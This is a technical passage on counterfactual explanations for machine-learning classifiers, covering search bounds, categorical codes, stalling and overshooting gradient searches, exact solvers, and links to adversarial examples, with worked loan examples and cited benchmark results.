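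A second option is to clip values inside the objective. The optimiser can move a value anywhere, but the model receives the clipped version. Once a value is past its limit, small changes to it don't change the model's output, so the gradient of the prediction term is zero for that feature and the search can get stuck.

The third is a change of variables. For a feature with limits L and U, the search works on an unrestricted number u and computes

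x′ = L + (U − L)(tanh(u) + 1)/2

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x′ stays between L and U whatever u is. But x′ equals L or U only when u is infinite. In tabular data many people start exactly at a limit, such as zero missed payments, so the software has to widen the range slightly to represent them.

With the best of seven prediction terms, all three methods succeeded on all 1,000 handwritten-digit test cases. In the average case, the mean distance was 3.41 with projection, 3.47 with the change of variables and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. With one of the weaker prediction terms, the success rate ranged from 44% for the change of variables to 74% for projection. The choice of method therefore mattered much less with a good prediction term.

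*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2020) introduced DiCE, which lets the user set a permitted range for each feature of a counterfactual. In the paper's example, income cannot rise above 200,000.

### When the range contains no counterfactual

With a linear score, it is easy to check in advance whether a bounded search can succeed. If feature k may change by at most B_k in either direction, the largest possible gain in the score is

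sum over k of |w_k| × B_k

and a counterfactual exists exactly when this is at least m, the gain that the applicant needs.

Suppose the search can change each of the loan applicant's features by at most three standard deviations either way, which is £37,500 of income and 15 years in the job. With the original weights, she can gain up to 3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 4.2 points. She needs 2, and the earlier answer of £40,000 and seven years is still valid because it is well inside the limits. With the flat weights, she can gain at most 0.42, so no counterfactual exists within the limits. The search should report this instead of advising her to earn £220,000 and stay for 61 years.

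Any limit below 14.3 standard deviations leads to the same report, because the flat score requires at least that many on both features.

It matters more when the bank requires a higher probability of repayment. A probability of 0.9 requires a gain of almost exactly 4.2 with the original weights. Without the limit, the answer was an income of about £62,000 and 13.5 years in the job. With the limit, income stops at £57,500 and time in the job rises to about 16 years, which uses nearly the full range of both features. A probability of 0.99 cannot be reached within the limit. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, likewise warn that a person may be able to get approved at a 50% threshold but not at 80%.

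Ustun and colleagues prove two results that show why bounds matter so much. If features have no bounds, anyone can flip the decision of a linear classifier that uses at least one changeable feature and doesn't give everyone the same answer. If all features have bounds and at least one cannot change, some people may have no way to flip the decision. An unbounded search on a linear score will therefore always find a change that flips the decision, even if the changeable features barely affect the score.

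The weighted objective also does not show by itself that a search has failed. In the flat case, raising λ moves a bounded search to the corner of the permitted region, with an income of £57,500 and 16 years in the job. Her predicted chance of repaying there is 17%, so the bank still refuses. If the software returns this point without checking the decision, the result is worse than the absurd one, because it looks like sensible advice. Navas-Palencia (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling*, makes the related objection that methods that only try to get close to the wanted outcome may be unable to prove that no counterfactual exists. Such a proof can be as valuable as a counterfactual in studies of fairness.

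Scorecards, which many banks use, limit how much each feature can change the score because they divide the feature into bins and give set points for each bin. In Navas-Palencia's example, an external risk estimate below 59.5 earns 5.43 points and one of 65.5 or more earns 25.44. No applicant can gain more than about 20 points from this feature, however high the estimate rises. The maximum achievable score is the sum of the points for each feature's best bin, and no search can reach a target above it.

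Neural networks have no such simple sum, but the score can rise by at most a known maximum for the gradient's length times the distance to the farthest corner of the region. A target beyond this limit is unreachable, and a target within it may be unreachable too. A failed gradient search doesn't prove that it is, because the search may have stalled. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) treats certification as a separate task, "recourse verification", in which a method must establish that a model gives the same prediction after every permitted action.

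Someone also has to choose the bounds. Ustun and colleagues recommend loose ones for features such as income, because an overly strict limit can produce a false report of failure. They accept that loose bounds allow some drastic changes, such as raising income from $50,000 to $1 million, and expect an audit to catch these by their high values on the cost function. For diabetes, Wachter and colleagues used the range of the training data, which depends on the most extreme person in it. If one past applicant earned $1 million, that range would allow the search to suggest the same income to everyone.

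### Categories

Limiting race to a range from 0 to 1 still allows impossible values such as 0.49. Running the search once with each possible value fixed took only two runs for this yes-or-no feature, but each further categorical feature multiplies the number of runs. Russell estimates that this approach would take about four million runs per explanation on a credit dataset from FICO, the American credit-scoring company.

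Software usually represents a category with a one-hot code, which has a separate 0-or-1 indicator for each possible value and sets exactly one of them to 1. This avoids treating occupation number 4 as twice occupation number 2. Gradient search can still set the teacher and nurse indicators to 0.5 each, or set every occupation's indicator to 1. For neural networks, *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) replaces the indicators during the search with a continuous approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, so that the search can use the classifier's gradient to change them.

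Measuring the distance between categories is a further problem. Mothilal and colleagues found no natural way to do it, so they count every change of category as 1. They considered basing the distance on how common each value is, but rejected this because a new degree is hard to get no matter how many people have one.

Russell's 2019 method handles the codes exactly for linear models. The FICO data need this because one column can mix numbers with codes. "Months since most recent delinquency", for example, contains either a number of months or a special value. The value −7 means the person has no delinquencies, and −9 means there is no record. A change from −7 to −8 is numerically as small as a change from 7 months to 8, but it changes the meaning.

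Russell gives each special value j an indicator d_j and adds another, d_c, for "an ordinary number". The constraints amount to

sum over j of d_j + d_c = 1, with every indicator 0 or 1

F + (L − F)d_c ≤ c ≤ F + (U − F)d_c

where c is the numerical part, L and U are its limits, and F is a fixed default value. If d_c is 1, c can be anything from L to U. If d_c is 0, the second line forces c to equal F, and one of the special values applies. An integer-programming solver then finds the nearest point that satisfies these constraints and crosses the boundary. The method requires a score on the right side of the cut-off instead of exactly at it, because switching a category makes the score jump and can carry it past the boundary.

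Russell reran the law school example with the five students from the published article, using logistic regression in place of the network. Russell's method returned race as 0 or 1 without separate runs. It also produces further explanations by forbidding changes it has already suggested, and these made the bias plain. One student who was not black had an exam score of 48, the highest in the data, and the model predicted an above-average grade. Changing only the student's race to black lowered the prediction to below average.

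The first explanations for the FICO data are often short and useful. One applicant learns that the only thing wrong with the application is a missing external risk estimate. A search that treated −9, the code for a missing estimate, as an ordinary number could easily have missed this.

Even with valid codes, the changes can be large. The law student with an exam score of 18.3 would have needed 36.4. One FICO applicant would have needed credit accounts with an average age of 352 months (about 29 years) instead of 37 months. The method also requires a linear score, so it cannot explain the network in the original law school experiment.

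The constraints also apply to each feature separately, so their values can contradict each other. The last explanation for the same FICO applicant changes 13 features. The oldest account would have to be 803 months old, or almost 67 years. The total number of accounts would have to be missing from the record, even though the number of instalment accounts with a balance would be eight. Russell includes such late explanations only for completeness and says they are not fit to give directly to an applicant.

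## Power plant and census data: searches that stall, stop short or overshoot

A distant boundary can lead to bad results, but gradient search can also fail when an ordinary counterfactual is nearby. The search may never leave the starting point, stop before crossing the boundary, or run far past it.

### Ten methods and a power plant

Leofante and colleagues published the clearest recent evidence in April 2026. One of their four datasets comes from a power plant with gas and steam turbines. A model uses temperature, atmospheric pressure, humidity and steam pressure to predict whether the plant will meet a production target, and a counterfactual shows the operator how those conditions would have to change for the plant to meet it. The other datasets cover wine quality, diabetes and concrete strength.

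Because sensors can fail, the study deletes one, two or three values from each test input and fills the gaps in three ways. Mean imputation inserts the feature's average, k-nearest neighbours (KNN) uses values from similar records, and MICE predicts each missing value from the other features. The study then uses ten counterfactual methods to explain a small ReLU network's decisions on the completed inputs.

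The Wachter method was the only one that sometimes missed the target class, with an average validity of 84.6%, plus or minus 14.3 points. On the power plant data, with two of the four readings missing, it succeeded for 65% of inputs after KNN imputation, 77% after MICE and 93% after mean imputation. The other nine methods always succeeded, so a valid counterfactual existed for each of these inputs. Leofante and colleagues attribute the Wachter method's failures to local minima.

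The 93% probably makes the method look better than it is. The target class is the opposite of the model's decision on the true readings, and replacing half of those readings with averages can move an input into the target class before the search starts, leaving nothing to change. The study's results for recourse validity are consistent with this explanation. Recourse validity is the share of cases in which the recommended change would flip the decision if the operator applied it to the true readings. For the Wachter method, it was 45% after KNN imputation and 43% after MICE, but only 28% after mean imputation.

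Recourse validity can be low even when the optimiser works perfectly. Suppose a model outputs yes when two numbers add up to at least 4. The true input is (1, 1), but the first number is missing and the software fills in a 2. The search correctly finds that adding 1 to the second number changes the output for (2, 1) to yes. The same change to the true input gives (1, 2), which adds up to only 3, so the output is still no.

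Leofante and colleagues also varied the Wachter method's settings. Their λ weights the distance term and runs from 0, where distance is ignored, to 1, where only distance matters. On the concrete data, recourse validity stayed high even at 0.98. Going below 0.8 made no further difference on either the concrete or the power plant data. If the two weights add to 1, as the range of λ suggests, these values correspond to a λ of about 0.02 and 0.25 in the 2017 notation.

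A higher learning rate, which means larger steps, helped, as did a larger stopping margin, the amount by which the search must pass the boundary before it stops. The study suggests that larger steps carry the input further past the boundary before the search can stop. If so, the overshoot protects against errors in the filled-in values. But recourse validity stayed at around 80% even when distance had no weight in the search. That figure reflects both stalled searches and successful searches from wrong readings, so it doesn't measure how often the optimiser fails, but it suggests that giving distance less weight won't solve the problem.

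The study's distances allow a comparison with MCE, an exact solver that Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*. The table below also includes binary linear search, which picks a random training example from the target class and looks for the nearest valid point on the line towards it. Each figure is the sum of the absolute changes in all features, with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1. Two values are missing throughout.

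| Data and imputation | MCE | Wachter method | Binary linear search | Validity of Wachter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete, mean | 0.44 | 0.69 | 1.07 | 100% |
| Power plant, MICE | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 77% |
| Power plant, mean | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 93% |

The concrete row is the fairest comparison because every search in it succeeded. In that row, the Wachter method's counterfactuals were 57% further away than the exact solver's. The power plant averages include failed searches, and a search that barely moves adds little distance, so the difference between 0.54 and 0.52 is almost no evidence about the quality of the successful searches. The study also measures distance from the true input rather than the imputed input where the search began, so part of every figure is imputation error.

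With mean imputation on the power plant data, looking up the nearest training example of the target class gave the same average distance as gradient descent, 0.58, and never failed.

### Half a minute per failure

An older benchmark shows a larger gap between simple and complicated models. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 methods using an open-source library of the same name. One dataset, Adult, contains US census records from 1994, which the models use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With logistic regression, the Wachter method found a counterfactual for everyone predicted to earn $50,000 or less, in 0.03 seconds on average. With a neural network, it found one for 50% of such people and took 15.7 seconds on average. The network's predictions were correct for 84% of people and the logistic regression's for 83%.

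On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among criminal defendants in Florida, the method succeeded for 66% of people when the model was a neural network, taking 10.9 seconds per person. With logistic regression, it succeeded for everyone, taking 0.02 seconds per person. On a third dataset, about credit, it succeeded for everyone with either model in 0.02 seconds or less, so neural networks don't always make the search slow or unreliable.

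If the successful searches with the network were as fast as those with logistic regression, the failed ones must have averaged about 31 seconds on Adult and 32 on COMPAS. These similar averages suggest that the stuck searches ran until they reached a time limit of half a minute.

Other methods could reach the boundary for these people. Growing Spheres, which samples random points in ever larger spheres around the input until one has the wanted class, succeeded for everyone in Adult in about 0.01 seconds. DiCE, which also uses gradients, did so in 0.13 seconds.

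### A confident model stalls the search

The bank's loan model shows how a search can stall even when the boundary is close. Suppose its two original weights are multiplied by four, to 3.2 for income and 2.4 for years in the job, and b stays at 0. The boundary doesn't move, because the score there is zero and four times zero is zero. But the applicant's score falls from −2 to −8, and her predicted chance of repaying falls from 12% to 0.03%. If only her income can change, a raise of £31,250 gets her the loan under either model.

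Suppose the prediction term is the squared error on the probability p, with a target of 0.5. Before multiplying by λ, the rate at which this term falls as the score rises is

2(0.5 − p) × p(1 − p)

We call this the pull. The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the probability curve, which is almost flat when the model is confident. The pull is 0.080 at a score of −2 but 0.00034 at −8, about 240 times weaker, even though the prediction is further from the target. The larger weights partly offset this, so the pull on her income is about 60 times weaker.

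With the L1 distance and a MAD of one standard deviation, income starts to move only if λ times the pull times the weight exceeds 1. λ must be above 16 with the original weights and above 930 with the larger ones. At λ = 100, the confident model's search doesn't move because her starting point is a local minimum, even though the sum of the two terms is about 25 at her present income and would be 2.5 at the boundary.

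Raising λ gets the search moving but later makes it overshoot. With λ = 2,000 and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step of plain gradient descent raises her income by about £140. The pull, which λ multiplies, grows as her score improves. After 22 steps, the total raise is about £21,000 and the pull is more than 150 times stronger than at the start. The 23rd step takes the raise to about £65,500, more than twice what she needs.

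Adam adapts its step sizes, so a weak pull doesn't slow it down much and a huge λ doesn't produce huge steps. But when the distance term pulls harder than the prediction term, the overall slope still leads back to the start. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, found that their searches with Adam sometimes got stuck at the starting point, particularly with the Wachter objective. They switched to gradient descent with momentum, which adds a share of the previous step to each new one, and the searches then moved away from the starting point.

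### Regions with no slope at all

Saturation of this kind doesn't explain the failures on census data, because CARLA's version of the Wachter method used cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, instead of squared error. If the model gives the wanted class probability p, the cross-entropy loss is −log p. The size of its gradient with respect to the score is 1 − p, which stays close to 1 when p is near 0.

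A flat score defeats every loss function. Suppose a bank's network has a single ReLU unit and computes

f = −2 + 4 × max(0, income)

with income in standardised form. The applicant's income is −1.6, so the unit is off, the score is −2, and a small raise changes nothing. The slope is exactly zero. The boundary is at an income of 0.5, which would take a raise of about £26,000. A gradient search that starts from her present income won't find it.

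The score of a larger network is also flat wherever all the units in one layer are off. The census network in CARLA narrows to three units in its last hidden layer, so this happens whenever those three are off together. Flat regions could account for many of the failures, but CARLA doesn't identify the cause, and ordinary local minima could produce the same figures.

The score from a decision tree or random forest is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, because each tree gives the same output to every input in the same leaf. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023), which introduces a software package built around gradient search, leaves such models to other methods. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* suggests Nelder–Mead when the objective has no usable gradient. This method compares the objective at a few points and moves the worst one, but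 if all of the points are in the same flat region, the prediction term still gives it no direction.

The obvious remedy for a flat region is to restart the search from another point. In the example above, a search that starts from someone with an above-average income has a slope to follow. But each restart requires another full search, and each failure takes 30 seconds. A random start may also be far from the applicant and lead to a boundary that is far from her too, so the software has to compare several results and keep the nearest.

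### Choosing a prediction term that doesn't overshoot

Replacing the prediction term can prevent a stall caused by saturation, but some replacements make overshooting worse. The table below compares five replacements. The pulls are measured on the score, as before. The last column gives the raise that minimises the sum when λ = 100, using the bank's original weights and with only income allowed to change. The applicant needs a raise of £31,250.

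| Prediction term | Pull at score −8 | Pull at −2 | Pull at the boundary | Raise at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on probability, target 0.5 | 0.00034 | 0.080 | 0 | £29,700 |
| Squared error on probability, target 1 | 0.00067 | 0.18 | 0.25 | £68,900 |
| Cross-entropy for approval | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | £99,500 |
| Squared error on score, target 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 | £31,150 |
| Hinge loss on score | 1 | 1 | 1 | £46,900 |

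A target of 1 is common; Slack and colleagues, for example, use it in their general formula. With this target, each tenfold increase in λ pushes the search in this example roughly another £18,000 deeper into the approved region. The boundary stays in place, although the result can look like the far-boundary problem.

Cross-entropy prevents the stall but overshoots more than any of the other losses. *Counterfactual Training* applies it to the network's raw scores, along with an L1 penalty on distance. The size of the overshoot depends heavily on λ. If the software starts at λ = 1 and doubles it until the bank approves, it stops at λ = 4 with a raise of about £43,600.

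The gradient of squared error on the raw score grows with the input's distance from the boundary and falls to zero at the boundary. The hand calculations for the linear loan score used this loss, and a slightly higher target removed the small shortfall there. However, the gradient can become too large for the step size. In this example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a λ above about 156, each step of plain gradient descent crosses the boundary and lands further away on the other side. The software then has to take smaller steps as it raises λ.

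DiCE uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score). Its gradient with respect to the score is constant until the score reaches 1, a probability of 73%, and then becomes zero. The applicant needs a further £15,600 of income to meet this margin, though whoever runs the search can replace the 1 with a smaller number. The hinge loss may be part of the reason DiCE succeeded on the census data, but CARLA doesn't test the losses separately.

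### Stopping at the boundary, or going back to it

Another way to limit overshoot is to check the model's decision after every step and stop at the first approval. The search then overshoots by at most one step, which is small with Adam and a low learning rate. Momentum makes the step larger. With the common setting of 0.9, repeated gradients in one direction can build up to a step ten times the normal size, and the search keeps moving for a while after those gradients vanish.

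A search that stops at the first approval can also miss a closer counterfactual. In the loan example, when both features can change and λ is large, gradient descent on the raw score first moves towards a point with £20,000 more income and six more years in the job, at an L1 distance of 2.8. If the search continued after reaching the boundary, it would move along it to the nearest point, a raise of £31,250 at a distance of 2.5.

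A line search corrects overshoot afterwards. It extends the earlier test for a closer boundary by repeatedly halving the straight line between the counterfactual and the original input. At each step it evaluates the model at the midpoint. If the model approves the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new counterfactual. If not, it becomes the new end of the line on the original input's side. Ten repetitions reduce the £65,500 raise from the earlier example to within £64 of the £31,250 she needs. This takes ten model evaluations and no gradients, so there is little reason to leave it out. Like the test, it misses nearer boundaries in other directions. Binary linear search has the same weakness, and on the concrete data it went more than twice as far as the exact solver.

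CARLA measures some of this waste by resetting each changed feature to its original value, one at a time, and counting how often the decision stays favourable. A nearest counterfactual would have a count of zero, because any reset that kept the decision favourable would produce a closer counterfactual. For census data and the neural network, the Wachter method averaged 4.45 unnecessary changes per counterfactual, against 0.53 for DiCE. On the credit data, it had a 100% success rate but averaged 6.56 unnecessary changes.

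### Nearly the same person, twenty times the distance

Even with a good slope and a sensible loss, a search that goes downhill from its starting point may end up in the wrong place. *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (2024) describes this problem for scores with many peaks, where the steepest direction near the input can differ from the direction that leads to another class. Methods that cross the boundary without following the local slope avoid this problem, but according to the same paper they tend to make many unnecessary changes and end up far from the best point.

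Slack and colleagues showed how severe this problem can be by building models that exploit it. They imagined a lender that wants to pass a fairness audit while favouring one group. The lender trains a network together with a small shift in the input values. On unchanged inputs, the auditor's search finds equally distant counterfactuals for both groups. When the lender secretly applies the shift to the favoured group's inputs first, the same search finds much closer counterfactuals for that group. In the paper's example, the shift changes a man's age by half a year.

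One experiment used data on US communities, with 99 features and a network that predicts violent crime. The favoured group was communities that are not predominantly black. The Wachter method found counterfactuals at an average distance of 35.7 for predominantly black communities and 35.3 for the others, which looks fair. After the shift, the average for the others fell to 1.76, about a twentieth of what it had been. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for a model trained normally.

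The distance of 1.76 is measured from the original, unshifted input. So a valid counterfactual existed at that distance, but the search returned one 20 times further away.

With the normally trained model, the same shift had no such effect, and the favoured group's average went from 19.1 to 21.4. These experiments therefore show what an adversary can do, but not how often ordinary networks behave this way. The attack also worked on other gradient-based methods, though less well. It reduced distances in the communities data by a factor of 4.5 for DiCE and 2.6 for a method that steers towards typical examples.

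Starting the search from a noisy copy of the input was the best defence. An adversary who trained against it achieved a reduction of only 1.2 times, and the model's accuracy fell to 75.3%, which makes the attack easier to notice. Random starts allowed a reduction of 4.3 times. Starting from the average of the favourably classified inputs hardly helped, allowing a reduction of 16.9 times. Searching over fewer features or using a smaller network also weakened the attack, but the smaller network reduced accuracy from about 80% to 72%.

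An exact search would rule out this kind of gap. If one person has a counterfactual at distance D, someone who differs from them by ε can reach the same counterfactual with a change of at most D + ε. The distances to their nearest counterfactuals can therefore differ by at most ε.

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* proves that the nearest counterfactuals of two such people are at most 2ε + 2D apart, a bound loose enough for them to get different advice. Someone halfway between two boundaries might be told that she needs a higher income, while someone almost identical is told that he needs more years in the job. Both changes would be about equally large, so this is much less unfair than a 20-fold difference in size.

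### Exact solvers and what they cost

Exact methods replace gradient-based search with a series of yes-or-no questions. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) introduced one such method, MACE, in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*. MACE translates the model, the distance measure and any rules about permitted changes into a logical formula. An automated solver then determines whether any input within a given distance satisfies the formula.

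On a scale where the largest possible distance is 1, MACE first checks whether there is a counterfactual within 0.5. If there is, it checks 0.25 next, and if not, 0.75. Ten checks determine the nearest distance to within 0.001, and 17 to within 0.00001. Each check that finds no counterfactual also proves that none exists within that distance, so MACE can return a distance below which there are no counterfactuals, which gradient search can't do. A large change from MACE therefore means that the boundary is far away.

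MACE doesn't need slopes, so it works for trees and forests. It turns each path from the root of a tree to a leaf into a list of conditions, such as "income above £30,000 and no missed payments". On three datasets, including the census data, it took between about one second and two minutes per person for these models. It was much slower for neural networks. For one with just two layers of ten units, the average time ranged from about a minute on COMPAS to more than 12 hours on the census data.

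Most of the difficulty comes from the ReLU units. Each is either on or off, and a solver may have to consider a great many combinations. Mohammadi and colleagues give each unit a switch a, which is 0 or 1. If z is the value going into the unit, ẑ is the value coming out, and z always lies between l and u, they require

ẑ ≥ 0, ẑ ≥ z, ẑ ≤ u × a, ẑ ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force ẑ to equal z. When a = 0, the first and third force ẑ to be 0. These conditions reproduce the network exactly in a form that an integer-programming solver can handle.

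The limits l and u make the method fast. A unit is always off if u is below zero and always on if l is above zero, and in either case the solver can drop its switch. One version of the method therefore starts with a tiny region around the applicant, where few units can change state, and doubles its size until it contains a counterfactual. It then narrows down the distance by repeated halving, as MACE does.

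For networks with two layers of ten units, the exact method of Mohammadi and colleagues found closer counterfactuals than DiCE in less time. It found one for every person, while DiCE found none for 2 of 500 people in the census data. With larger networks, DiCE was faster, but its counterfactuals were still much further away. Rounding problems in the solver also caused the exact method to fail in some of these larger cases and to return distances that were too long in others. Because the method's theoretical guarantee does not always hold in the software, Mohammadi and colleagues recommend running two versions and comparing the answers.

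Checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. But many models used for loan decisions are small, and for those an exact solver seems the better default. For networks too large for an exact solver, gradient search is a reasonable substitute if it uses a loss on the raw score, several starting points, including noisy copies of the input, and a line search at the end.

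## Handwritten digits and vibration signals: changes no real example would show

An exact solver guarantees the nearest counterfactual but doesn't guarantee that it is realistic. An image or a signal has hundreds or thousands of features, and a search can cross the decision boundary by changing each of them very slightly. The resulting counterfactual is valid and close to the original, but no real example would look like it.

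### How a digit can change class but keep its shape

Researchers often test this on MNIST, a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 features. Suppose a linear score separates threes from eights, pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is about 0.1 or −0.1. The score of one 3, written in white on black, must rise by 2 for the image to count as an 8.

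If the model had only two features with weights this small, each would have to change by 10, which is ten times its whole range. With 784 pixels, ‖w‖² is 7.84, and the formula from the loan example, m w/‖w‖², changes each pixel by only 0.026. The image would still look like the same 3. The flat loan score had a distant boundary because it had only two features, each with little effect. Each pixel has just as little effect here, but the boundary is close because there are so many of them.

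Black pixels can't get darker, so in a bounded search perhaps only half the pixels can change in a useful direction. Those would each change by 0.05, which is still hard to see.

The L1 distance produces specks instead, because it concentrates the change on the pixels with the largest weights. Turning one black pixel fully white adds only about 0.1 to the score, so the search turns about 20 pixels white, wherever they are in the image. Closing the two open loops of the 3 would make it look like an 8, but neither distance is smaller when the white pixels join up into a stroke.

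Wachter and colleagues, who wanted counterfactuals to come from a "possible world", suggested calculating changes in income and career together so that they would be consistent. The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, for whom a counterfactual statement is true if it holds in the closest possible world where its condition is met. According to Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Lewis thought that close worlds must preserve the laws of nature, while differences in particular facts matter little. A sum of pixel differences does almost the opposite, because it increases with every changed fact but includes no penalty for breaking a regularity.

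### Noisy digits and an impossible tenant

In *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models*, Shao and Kersting (2022) ran the Wachter method on pairs of digits such as 3 and 8 or 1 and 7. Their classifier was a sum-product network, a model that can compute both an input's probability and its class. It classified 98% of test digits correctly.

The Wachter method changed the class every time, but Shao and Kersting describe the images as "quite wiggly and noisy". The table shows the average log density of each method's counterfactuals under the same network. A higher value means the counterfactuals are more like the data. CEM and FACE are designed to keep counterfactuals realistic.

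| Method | Success rate | Average log density |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter method | 100% | −738.5 |
| CEM | 90% | −735.1 |
| FACE | 54% | −733.7 |
| Shao and Kersting's method | 71% | −725.1 |

FACE always returns a real training image, so its row shows what real digits score. The gap of 4.8 between it and the Wachter method means that a typical Wachter digit is about 120 times less probable than a typical real one. (CEM's success rate is generous, because it counts a change to any other class.)

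Some of the noise may come from the search settings. The Wachter searches on digits used Adam with a learning rate of 0.5, so the first step changed every pixel with a nonzero gradient by about 0.5, half the range from black to white. The searches also stopped early only when every test image had changed class, so images that changed class quickly kept being altered.

The same study has a clearer example from German credit data. One applicant has a guarantor, owns a home and has no other instalment plans. In the Wachter counterfactual, the applicant has instalment plans with both a bank and a store, rents a home, and also lives in it for free. Every code is a valid 0 or 1, unlike the race of −0.65 in the law school example, but the dataset allows only one kind of housing per person. The Wachter counterfactuals on these data were almost 900 times less probable than the real applicants that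 FACE returned.

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) had already argued in *FACE* that the nearest counterfactual often lies where there are few data points. They compared their method with Wachter's on artificial data with two features, not on digits. They also argued that classifiers tend to be least reliable in sparse regions, especially near the decision boundary, so a loan applicant who follows advice that leads there may get the loan and then default on it.

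Freiesleben reproduces examples by Arnaud Van Looveren and Janis Klaise in which digits change sensibly. Their method, published in 2019, guides the search with typical examples of the target class. In one example, a 5 differs from a 6 only in the line at the lower left, where a person would also draw it. Freiesleben shows these examples beside images from a study of attacks. In one of those images, a few random dots around a 0 make a network classify it as a 5.

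### The same step as an attack

The resemblance to an attack is mathematical as well as visual. Each step of DeepFool, the image attack from the loan example, changes the input by

δ = −f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score at x. For a linear score, the gradient is w. The loan applicant's score was −2 and w was (0.8, 0.6), so DeepFool would change her features by (1.6, 1.2). That is exactly the raise of £20,000 and the six more years in the job that the Wachter method approaches as λ grows.

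Pawelczyk and colleagues proved this equivalence, which holds in the limit, for linear scores with the target at the cut-off. They also compared the Wachter method with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises

c × max(0, −2f(x′)) + ‖x′ − x‖²

for a two-class model. They find that this attack moves the input by cw, and so agrees with the Wachter limit if c = m/‖w‖². In fact, any larger c works as well. Once the score reaches 0, the first term vanishes and the second pulls the input back, so the minimum stays on the boundary. For the loan applicant, every c of 2 or more gives exactly (1.6, 1.2), whereas the squared error always falls slightly short.

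Neural networks have no single w, so Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the similarity between counterfactuals and adversarial attacks on census and COMPAS data. For each person, they ranked the features by how the counterfactual changed them, did the same for the attack, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same. For the Wachter method, the average correlation with DeepFool was 0.97 on COMPAS and 0.93 on the census data. With the Carlini–Wagner attack, it was 0.93 on COMPAS and 0.92 on the census data.

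These figures compare directions, so they don't show whether the changes were equally large. They also don't show that the counterfactuals were bad, because two methods that both look for the nearest point across a boundary should find similar points whether or not the model's decision there is reliable. Pawelczyk and colleagues nevertheless ask whether anyone wants explanations that resemble attacks, and how a decision maker could tell the two apart.

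### When a counterfactual is also an error

In 2020, Freiesleben proposed a way to tell counterfactuals from adversarial examples. Wachter et al.'s 2017 paper described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", and others replied that the two serve different aims, since an attacker hides a change and an explainer points it out. Freiesleben agrees that the aims differ but thinks this difference can't be used to define the two. A person might want a counterfactual in order to cheat, and an attacker might want a realistic image because it is harder to notice.

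On this view, adversarial examples differ from counterfactuals mainly in that the model must get them wrong. A perfect digit classifier would give the true label to every image that has one. A search could still turn a 3 into the nearest image that it classifies as a 9, but that image would really be a 9, so the classifier would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

Second, a counterfactual has to be the closest input with another classification, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose, and a slightly more distant one may work better against other models. Closeness matters more in an explanation because any unnecessary change looks like a reason for the decision. If a counterfactual raises an applicant's income and also changes her gender, she will think that her gender counted against her, even if the change in income alone would have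 been enough.

Whether the model is wrong depends on facts outside the model. In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which doesn't change her chance of repaying. *Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations* (Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon, 2024) aims to filter out such advice with a verification step that accepts a proposed change only if it appears to alter the true class probabilities rather than merely fool the classifier. The paper distinguishes this from the problem of causation, which it illustrates with an applicant who rents a P.O. box in a wealthy neighbourhood. The address may correlate with repayment in the data, but renting the box doesn't help the applicant repay.

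Freiesleben's definition of adversarial examples also leaves out many counterfactuals that are useless as explanations. An unreadable smudge has no true label, so a model that classifies it as an 8 has not misclassified it. Likewise, no student has a race of −0.65, so there is no true grade to compare with the prediction.

The same search produces attacks on images and often usable advice on tables. Freiesleben argues that this is because real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a short step from one usually leads somewhere the training data never covered. Tables have fewer features with simpler dependencies, and a search that uses L1 distance to change only one or two features often leaves those dependencies intact, though the German credit example shows that it doesn't always.

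### Vibration signals and wing beats

*IMFACT* (Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactuals on two datasets of signals recorded over time. One contains vibrations from an electric drive that is either healthy or has one of two faults. The other contains the wing beats of different species of fruit fly. In both, the signal's frequencies distinguish the classes, rather than any single moment.

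The study ran four methods on the same 50 randomly chosen test signals from each dataset, with a small convolutional network as the classifier. It measured plausibility as the share of a counterfactual's points that fall within the range of values seen in the target class.

| Data | Method | Validity | Euclidean distance | Points within range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | Wachter method | 58% | 14.8 | 94.7% |
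| Vibration | IMFACT | 100% | 18.9 | 93.9% |
| Vibration | Native Guide | 100% | 20.8 | 92.2% |
| Vibration | Glacier | 100% | 8.8 | 93.6% |
| Wing beats | Wachter method | 30% | 1.07 | 95.9% |
| Wing beats | IMFACT | 100% | 0.92 | 98.4% |
| Wing beats | Native Guide | 100% | 0.87 | 98.0% |
| Wing beats | Glacier | 36% | 3.55 | 19.8% |

The Wachter baseline often failed to change the class. This is limited evidence about gradient search, because the paper describes the baseline in one place as gradient optimisation from a random start and in another as "gradient-free". The baseline's distances also make it look better than it is, since Schlegel and colleagues say that the distances cover only the easier signals, for which the search succeeded.

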